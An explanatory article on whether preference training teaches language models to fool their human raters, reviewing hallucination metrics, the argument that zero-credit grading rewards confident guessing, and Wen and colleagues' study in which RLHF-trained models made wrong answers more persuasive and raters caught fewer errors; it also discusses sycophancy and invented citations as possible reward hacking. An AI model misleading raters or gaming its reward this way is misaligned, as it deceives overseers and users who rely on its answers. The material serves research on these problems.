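# What hallucination and error-rate trends show about whether AI models learn to fool their raters

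## How errors are counted, and what a fooled rater would change

Large language models write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. These chatbots sometimes hallucinate, which means they present a plausible but false statement as fact, such as a wrong birthday or a book that doesn't exist. Developers try to train models not to do this, partly by using human raters, who read a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The training then makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. Developers also use raters to assess finished models.

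Raters make mistakes, and if a wrong answer can win approval by looking right, training may make a model better at looking right without making it right more often. Rater exploitation means that a model gains approval through features that mislead raters into accepting wrong answers. Few studies test for it directly. People arguing about it in public tend to cite published hallucination rates instead, which rose for some OpenAI models in 2025 and have moved unevenly since. Whether those rates are relevant depends on how a chatbot learns, who checks its answers, and what the percentages measure.

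### From text predictor to chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts it until it predicts each next word well. The resulting model holds a great deal of information but does not converse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes what happened when Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, received the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, some executive orders and a note about calendars. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

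Some errors also come from pretraining. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but an obscure person's birthday follows none, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model trained to continue sentences will tend to give a date anyway.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where developers train the model on example questions with good answers so that it learns the format. Two other methods follow, and they matter more for hallucination because both reward the model for its own answers.

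Preference training is the stage that involves raters. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. Paying people to read every answer in training would cost far too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model then scores large numbers of the chatbot's answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A cheaper variant, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the chatbot directly from the pairs of answers and needs no reward model. Lambert cautions that the winning answer is often not correct, because raters only had to prefer it to the alternative, and sometimes both were wrong.

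The other method uses no raters, so there is no person to fool. It replaces the reward model with an automatic grader, a program or model that scores an answer against a known correct result. For mathematics, the grader compares the final answer with the right one, and for programming it runs the code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this as an advantage because it removes a component that a model could game. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, get much of their ability from this kind of training. A model can still pick up bad habits from an automatic grader, most obviously guessing if "I don't know" earns nothing.

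Real training runs mix these methods. Two openly documented model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then training with automatic graders. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used automatic graders for reasoning problems and reward models for general questions. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, developers of reasoning models and agents now often skip preference training. But Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

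Even a preference stage may involve few people. The one for OLMo 3 included 125,000 pairs that its developers built with a rule of thumb and another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks, through the training of the smaller OLMo 3 model, how often it agreed with whatever the user appeared to believe. The rate more than doubled in the preference stage and persisted through the stage with automatic graders. So a habit can arise where most of the judging isn't done by people, and it can last through the next stage. An error rate measured on the finished model reflects the whole sequence, so it can't show what each stage contributed.

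### What a rater does, and why wrong answers pass

Rating is repetitive work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI's version from internal documents. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several replies. Google also uses raters, through outside firms. Ten current and former workers at one of those firms spoke to the Guardian for *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025). One described picking the better of two responses and scoring them on whether they were true and cited accurate sources. Another had her time limit per task cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. A third had to check answers to questions on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he said he knew nothing about.

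Google told the Guardian that such ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a rater's mistake distorts Google's assessment of a model more than the model's training.

Other workers have also reported time pressure. Those who checked answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, more than half of the data workers with a target time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter or answer a union's questionnaire, and none of this establishes how many errors raters miss. Still, these accounts make it likely that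 many ratings are given without a real check.

Checking a date, two names and a reference in an answer may take a rater ten minutes, while judging whether the answer sounds knowledgeable takes ten seconds. A rater short of time relies on the quick judgement, and then a fluent wrong answer does as well as a fluent right one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists an assertive tone, agreement with the reader and length as features that earlier research had found to win approval for flawed answers. Raters took a similar shortcut in a pilot study for the paper's experiment. Programmers judging whether code was correct wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, so a program that failed only on complicated inputs would pass.

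Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes the score, which is a prediction of the rater's judgment, and raters judge correctness imperfectly. Where approval doesn't match correctness, a model can raise its score without getting better at the task.

Careless rating alone does not teach a model to fool its raters. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a contractor who had rated for several AI companies and said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices let errors through, but they favour no particular kind of answer, so a model learns only noise from them. But if thousands of raters prefer the confident version slightly more often than they should, the reward model learns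 that preference as a rule, and training then applies it consistently.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

Hallucinations are hard to count because one long answer may contain a dozen claims, some of them vague. Kalai and colleagues say this also makes hallucination hard to define. Most published figures come from short questions with a single right answer, which avoids this difficulty. Each response is then correct, wrong or an abstention, meaning the model declined to give a specific answer.

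Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the error rate is the share that it gets wrong. Together with the share of abstentions, they add up to 100%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) equates the error rate with the hallucination rate, as do OpenAI's system cards, the company's reports on tests of its new models. Some benchmarks instead define "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not get right. That share describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, and a clearer name for it is the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate.

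These two "hallucination rates" can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Take an invented test of 100 questions:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong | 24 | 30 |
| Abstained | 6 | 30 |
| Error rate | 24% | 30% |
| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | 24 of 30, or 80% | 30 of 60, or 50% |

Model X gives fewer wrong answers than Model Y to the same questions. But when Model X lacks an answer, it nearly always makes one up, while Model Y does so only half the time. Which model hallucinates less therefore depends on whether the rate is calculated over all questions or only over those the model lacks an answer to.

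The second measure can also rise simply because a model knows more. Suppose Model Y's developer improves it so that it correctly answers 20 of the 30 questions on which it used to abstain. It now has 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 abstentions. It gives no new wrong answers, so its error rate is still 30%, but its wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate has risen from 50% to 75%.

Real models show the same reversal on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). OpenAI researchers introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), and many later comparisons use it. One hired trainer wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed. A ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference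 answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

On this test, GPT-4o answered 60.8% of questions wrong and did not attempt 1.0%, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, answered 63.4% wrong and did not attempt 28.5%. GPT-4o has a slightly lower error rate but a much higher wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate, at about 98% against 69%.

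The trainers kept a question in SimpleQA only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models got it wrong, so the benchmark is deliberately hard for such models. An error rate of 60% on it is therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, which makes comparisons between models near the top of the scale less precise.

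### The errors that nobody catches

SimpleQA involves people, but they wrote the answer key. Nobody reads a model's response and decides whether to believe it. For rater exploitation that decision is the whole matter, and it needs its own number: the detection rate, the share of a model's wrong answers that a rater recognises as wrong. With it the arithmetic is short:

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

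Suppose Model A is wrong on 20% of questions and raters catch 60% of its errors. They miss errors on 8% of all questions. Its successor is wrong on only 12%, but its mistakes are more persuasive and raters catch 30% of them, so they miss errors on 8.4% of all questions. The published error rate has fallen by two fifths, but more falsehoods pass as true. Undetected errors would have fallen only if raters had caught more than a third of the successor's mistakes.

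The picture is worse for a developer who relies on the raters to count errors. The raters flagged errors in 12% of Model A's answers (60% of the 20% that were wrong) and in 3.6% of the successor's. By their count, errors fell by 70%, when the true drop was 40%. Exploitation would show in the gap between the raters' count and the answer key's.

The error rate can also rise while raters are fooled less often. If a later model is wrong on 25% of questions and raters catch 70% of its errors, they miss errors on 7.5% of questions, which is fewer than with Model A, even though the headlines would be about worsening hallucination.

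Rater exploitation therefore lowers the detection rate, which a benchmark that checks answers against a key does not measure. But the rate can also fall for other reasons. Tired raters, shorter timers or harder questions would lower it with no change in the model. Honest progress would lower it too, because a better model stops making obvious mistakes and the ones that remain are harder to catch. To deal with this, Wen and colleagues compared raters only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after preference training. In one task, raters had three minutes to judge answers to questions about a long passage. They recognised about 53% of the wrong answers before the training and about 30% after it. The drop in the invented example is therefore realistic in size, at least for the small model that Wen and colleagues trained.

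Published trends still provide some indirect evidence. If raters approve confident falsehoods and mark down "I don't know", preference training should produce more wrong answers and fewer abstentions, and grading against an answer key would show both. But several other things also affect both rates.

### Why an error rate can rise

The test may have changed. In the original SimpleQA, a response that names two candidates, one of them false, counts as incorrect even if the model hedges. In the revised version, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a hedged response that offers several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, so the same responses would get a lower error rate. Giving a model web search makes an even bigger difference, because the test then no longer measures what the model has stored.

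Outside short-question tests, a common measure is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. That share rises with length even when each claim is just as likely to be true, and answers may have grown longer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims contains an error about 18% of the time, and one with 30 claims about 45%.

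A model may make more errors because it stores fewer facts, as is typical of the small, cheap models that developers often release alongside large ones. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini both attempted about 99% of SimpleQA's questions, but GPT-4o was wrong on 60.8% and GPT-4o-mini on 90.5%. Lower accuracy with a similar abstention rate usually indicates missing knowledge.

When a model guesses more, the pattern is different, because it abstains less and gives more wrong answers while its accuracy stays about the same or rises slightly. OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models on SimpleQA is a clear example. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 24% and 22%.

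Guessing is also the explanation hardest to tell apart from fooled raters. A model can learn to guess from a hurried rater who prefers a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance, or from an automatic grader that gives no credit for abstaining. Only the rater was fooled, but the two models would look alike when scored against an answer key.

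## The argument that grading rewards confident guessing

The best-known explanation of why chatbots guess comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They released it as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. If they are right, error rates could stay high even if no rater is ever fooled by a wrong answer.

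### Why imitating true text still produces false statements

A model can repeat falsehoods from web text. To set that cause aside, Kalai and colleagues assume that every statement in the training text is true and ask whether a model that imitates the text will still produce false ones.

The argument links writing statements to classifying them as valid or not. A language model can serve as a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. The theorem shows that if this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also write many falsehoods.

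To make this exact, take a finite list of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Then test the classifier on a mixture. Half of the items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors on the list. For any pretrained model,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

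- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for most facts, since a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the texts above the cut-off as a group: δ is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the group and the group's actual share of the training text.

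Both kinds of classifier error imply that the model produces false text. If the classifier labels a false text valid, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The test includes it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model produces it more than twice as often as the test does. If the classifier labels valid texts false, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. These texts make up some share of the training text, and a calibrated model must draw about the same share of its output from texts at or below that cut-off. At most |V| of the texts there are valid, so the valid ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the output from that group must be false.

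The bound can be very tight, as with a birthday that never appears in the training text. If the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the right one. It is correct on the false half of the test and wrong on the true half, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

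A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, and the theorem allows for this through δ. Such a model gives all its probability to a response that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. Pretraining pushes δ down, because a model with a large δ predicts text badly. If the model gives too much probability to the texts above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training makes improvements of that kind. A good text predictor therefore has a small δ and must make errors on facts it can't tell apart from falsehoods.

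### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. They call the share of training examples that appear only once the singleton rate, and they adapt a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a butterfly collector catches many species only once, there are probably many others the collector hasn't caught at all. Likewise, a high singleton rate indicates that many birthdays are missing from the training text.

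The errors therefore don't have to fall on the birthdays that the model saw once. In the proof, a simple learner memorises every fact it has seen and makes errors only on the unseen ones. No learner can do better on those, because the true answer is independent of everything in the training data. One can imagine picking the answer at random after training has finished. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

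err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per birthday and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. That leaves a minimum error rate of about 18%, less δ. The memorising learner makes errors at roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible in this simplified setting.

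The singleton rate for country capitals is near zero because the training text repeats each one many times, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, because authors, libraries and other scholars repeat them, yet invented references are among the most familiar hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. That may well be true, but then the singleton bound doesn't explain invented references.

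Raters play no part in this, because nobody judges the model's answers during pretraining. The theorem also doesn't make hallucination permanent. The OpenAI preprint describes a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly. Post-training could move a chatbot in the same direction by teaching it to abstain, so something else must explain why it doesn't fully succeed.

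### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model has some probability p that its best guess is right. If it guesses, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A model that abstains scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p, the chance that its guess is right, is above zero. For a birthday that the model knows nothing about, p is 1/365, and the best strategy is still to name a date. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the right answer, as long as abstentions always score zero and some possible answer scores one.

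An error penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score of a guess is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. With a penalty of 1, t is 1/2, and the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 3, t is 3/4, and with a penalty of 9 it is 9/10. A model that is 80% sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points from giving it when the penalty is 1, and 0.2 points when the penalty is 3. When the penalty is 9, it can expect to lose a full point, so it should abstain. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in *Nature*.)

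A test can also give zero points for a wrong answer and t points for abstaining. This sets the same threshold, and Kalai and colleagues think it is easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Exams for people have long used such penalties. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college admission test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, according to *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. With L at 0.25, the threshold is 20%, the chance that a blind guess among five options is right. On average, students gained nothing by guessing blindly but did gain if they could first rule out even one option.

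### What popular benchmarks pay for

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks behind four well-known leaderboards to see how they grade "I don't know". The benchmarks cover science questions, mathematics, software repair, following instructions and several kinds of reasoning. Nine of the ten grade each item, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

The exception, WildBench, uses a language model as a judge to score replies to real users' messages from 1 to 10. The judge works from a description of what each score means, without an answer key. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, which probably includes most replies of "I don't know". A "fair" reply gets 5 or 6, and the description of "fair" explicitly allows factual errors and hallucinations. So a judge that detects a hallucination and follows these instructions may still score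 the reply above an honest "I don't know".

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. One of them, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. Another, HELM, includes tests that accept "I don't know", among them one on social bias where it is often the correct answer, but HELM's main leaderboard leaves these tests out. Developers have also begun to report other scores, such as the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite and which has a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The review is good evidence of how the headline benchmarks worked in mid-2025, but weaker evidence about 2026.

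In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, the ranking depends on the scoring rule. o4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy (24% to 22%), although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers (75% against 26%). If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Both scores are below zero, so either model would have done better by abstaining on every question. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

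For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the two models again (they call the newer one GPT-5-mini). This time they asked the questions both in the ordinary way and with an added instruction that explained the scoring and told the model to make its best guess:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
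| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's error rate without any change to the model. Once GPT-5-mini guessed as freely as o4-mini, it was slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing rather than greater knowledge.

GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong. In the ordinary setting, it was correct on about 43% of the questions it attempted. When it had to guess, it answered another 61.7% of all the questions and gained 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. The model had some internal signal of which questions it could answer, and used it to decide when to abstain.

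### An accuracy score that rejects a useful check

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from using methods that reduce hallucination. They applied a simple consistency check to four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the full SimpleQA test. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The idea is that a remembered fact comes out the same both times, while an invented one tends to vary.

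They published each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1. The second figure is accuracy minus the error rate, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the error rate, to within about a percentage point:

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
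| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 7 right ones. Most people who rely on a chatbot for facts would probably accept that trade. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy alone would reject the check.

Their proposed remedy is what they call an open rubric, in which the question itself states how the test will score errors and abstentions. They repeated the experiment with the rule added to each question. The scores below are points per question:

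| Model | No penalty, without check | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, without check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Now the check improved every score. Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that wrong guesses carried no penalty. The models adjust to the stated scoring rule, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering when they should have abstained.

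The gains in the no-penalty columns partly result from the experiment's design. A check that abstains can't raise accuracy, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues replaced it with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The abstaining check also already beat the baseline for all four models when the test used a penalty of 1 without telling the model. Much of the benefit therefore comes from penalizing errors at all. Stating the penalty mainly avoids arguments about how large it should be, and lets a model guess on one test and abstain on another.

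### How well each step holds up

The pretraining theorem is proved, and its weak points are its assumptions of error-free data, a finite list of texts and a calibrated model. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about the OpenAI paper, but the paper cites a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns as largely supporting the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

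Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the sharpest published case against the idea that incentives matter much. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, they argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns of words, with no representation of what it knows and no way to withhold an answer, so better scoring could change how often it guesses without removing the cause. Their evidence is an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. In their tests, it prevented all false answers.

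That experiment shows that an outside checker works where such a store of facts exists, but not that nothing else works. The claim that a transformer can't tell when to abstain also fits badly with GPT-5-mini, which abstained on questions where its guesses were right about 9% of the time and attempted questions where they were right about 43% of the time. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that abstaining is just another learned pattern, but if the pattern follows the model's chance of being right this closely, that is enough for the incentive argument. Kalai and colleagues don't cite the rebuttal in the *Nature* version, which appeared four months later, but they reject its general position there and describe hallucination as an outcome of training and evaluation, not an inherent defect.

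The proof that guessing raises the expected score under zero-credit grading is three lines long and hard to dispute, and the review established how common such grading is on the main leaderboards. The link from leaderboards to models has not been established. Kalai and colleagues write that benchmark scores "are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the choice of data and algorithms, but they don't measure this. They didn't compare a model trained with error penalties to one trained without them, or examine which methods developers had rejected for lowering accuracy. OpenAI's own announcement is more cautious than the paper's title, acknowledging that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

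The argument applies most directly where a developer trains a model with an automatic grader that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for everything else, because training then maximises that score. It applies less directly to leaderboards, because a developer can look at many measures before choosing a model. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, so the accuracy score evidently did not outweigh everything else.

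The LessWrong post's author raises the same difficulty, asking why hallucinations fell in leading models while benchmark scores kept rising, if post-training serves those scores. He or she had read only the paper's abstract and introduction, and allowed that the rest might answer this. The paper does answer it in part, since Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and argue only that accuracy scores make further progress harder. This claim is plausible but difficult to test, because it fits both falling rates and persistent ones.

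The paper also doesn't separate what a model can't do from what grading discourages. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate them for invented references, using 900 questions that asked for well-known sources, real but obscure sources, or sources that don't exist. A model that only lacks knowledge should invent references at similar rates for obscure and nonexistent sources, since it can produce neither. A model that has learned to invent should treat them differently, because the honest answer is different for each.

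Across twelve openly available models at different stages of training, post-training raised the rate of invented references from 4.8% to 56.7%. The rise wasn't concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted, but the study had only a moderate chance of detecting such a pattern. Naboulsi concludes that incentives may be responsible but that ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model asked for sources will tend to supply some. Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

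Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their remedy. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a test that states a penalty is less like real use than one that doesn't. The right penalty also varies with the question. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an overestimate of how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. Real answers can also include hedges such as "I would guess", but counting right, wrong and abstained answers misses these. A model that scores well when the question states the penalty might still judge the stakes badly when the user doesn't mention them.

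### A wrong answer that fools nobody

In this account the grader has the answer key, so it catches every error, including the wrong birthday, but takes no points away for them. A chatbot can therefore learn to be confident and often wrong without fooling the grader, and a high error rate could come from this kind of grading rather than from rater exploitation.

The distinction is less clear in practice because many automatic graders are language models. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A model can then gain from how a wrong answer looks, even though no person misjudged it.

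Whether the same incentive exists with human raters depends on how they treat an abstention. Let a right answer earn full approval, 1, and an error that the rater recognises earn 0. An error that the rater misses also earns 1, because it passes as right. Call the approval for an abstention b and the detection rate d. A guess that is right with probability p then earns 1 − d(1 − p) on average, and it beats abstaining when

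p > 1 − (1 − b)/d

If raters catch every error, d is 1 and the condition reduces to p > b, which is the threshold from the error-penalty formula with b in place of t. If such raters also give abstentions no approval, guessing is always the better strategy, as it is on a benchmark. Here too the raters aren't fooled; they just prefer some answer to none, perhaps because an abstention looks lazy or unhelpful.

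When raters miss errors, the threshold falls further, even if they give credit for abstaining. Suppose they value an abstention at half a right answer, so that b is 0.5. With perfect detection, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. At the 53% detection rate that Wen and colleagues measured before preference training, the threshold falls to about 6%. At the 30% they measured afterwards, guessing earns a higher expected score than abstaining even when the model has no chance of being right.

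There is less evidence on how favorably real raters judge abstentions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit the preference, but it cites earlier work for this and does not measure it. A preference for confidence also fits both explanations, since a rater may pick the confident answer because they believe it or because they find hedging annoying.

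Naboulsi's study includes a small simulation of a rater who never checks citations. The simulation used a preference model trained only on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. The model preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A hurried rater who takes citations as a sign of care would also reward invented ones. The simulation doesn't show that real raters behave this way.

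Both explanations describe incentives that can raise the error rate, but only raters' mistakes give a model a reason to make its errors harder to catch. An automatic grader that only compares a date with the answer key gives a bare "10 September" the same score as a paragraph of invented biography around that date. Human raters may accept a wrong answer if it is convincing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and an accepted answer scores 1. If raters catch 60% of errors, a guess scores 0.52 on average, and if they catch only 30%, it scores 0.76. With the answer key, it averages 0.20 however convincing it sounds.

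## Studies of whether people catch the errors of preference-trained models

To learn whether preference training changes how often people catch a model's errors, researchers have to measure that rate on the same model before and after the training, as Wen and colleagues did. Much of what people now say about fooled raters comes from their experiment, but other researchers have since reported problems in its code.

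### One model before and after preference training

Wen and colleagues used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Meta's Llama 2 answered questions about long passages, and DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs. Each passage question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined which answer was right. The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

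The team fine-tuned both models on example answers, then trained them with reinforcement learning. For the passages, they tried two reward models. They trained one to imitate people who had judged the same kind of answer and argument at their own pace, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies and pick the better one.

The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Programmers in their pilot study had relied on a couple of simple tests, so they used an automatic grader that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between the full set of tests and raters.

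To judge the passage answers, the team hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a practice round it kept 35, dropping those who were often wrong or who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming it kept 10 of 20 students. Raters had three minutes for an answer about a passage and ten for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements. They judged the model's answers to the same 250 questions before and after the training, without knowing which version had written each answer.

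| | Passages, reward from people judging the same task | Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming, reward from two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Detection rate before | 59.0% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| Detection rate after | 34.9% | 29.8% | 52.1% |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

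Approval rose in all three setups, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward came from people judging the same task, and by 18.3 points in programming. An "unsure" verdict counts as catching the error, so these figures, if anything, understate how often raters failed to recognize one.

Raters' overall error rate rose in every setup, reaching 58.5% in one passage setup, which is worse than random guessing. Greater trust alone would not necessarily raise this rate, because more trusting raters would accept more wrong answers but also reject fewer right ones.

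Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few easily fooled raters or a drop in effort could explain the result. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of raters made more mistakes after the model was trained. Raters used the full three minutes on the passage task both before and after the training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is the weakest statistically, since it depends on ten people and its p-value of 0.049 is just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

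The passage task was very hard for the raters from the start. Even before preference training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time with only two answers to choose from. An average passage ran to about 5,000 tokens, the word pieces that a model processes, and most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read it. The raters had three minutes, enough to skim the passage and read the model's argument, so they depended heavily on that argument. These figures therefore apply to hurried raters. Wen and colleagues didn't test how far more time or expertise would have helped.

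### How the wrong answers got through

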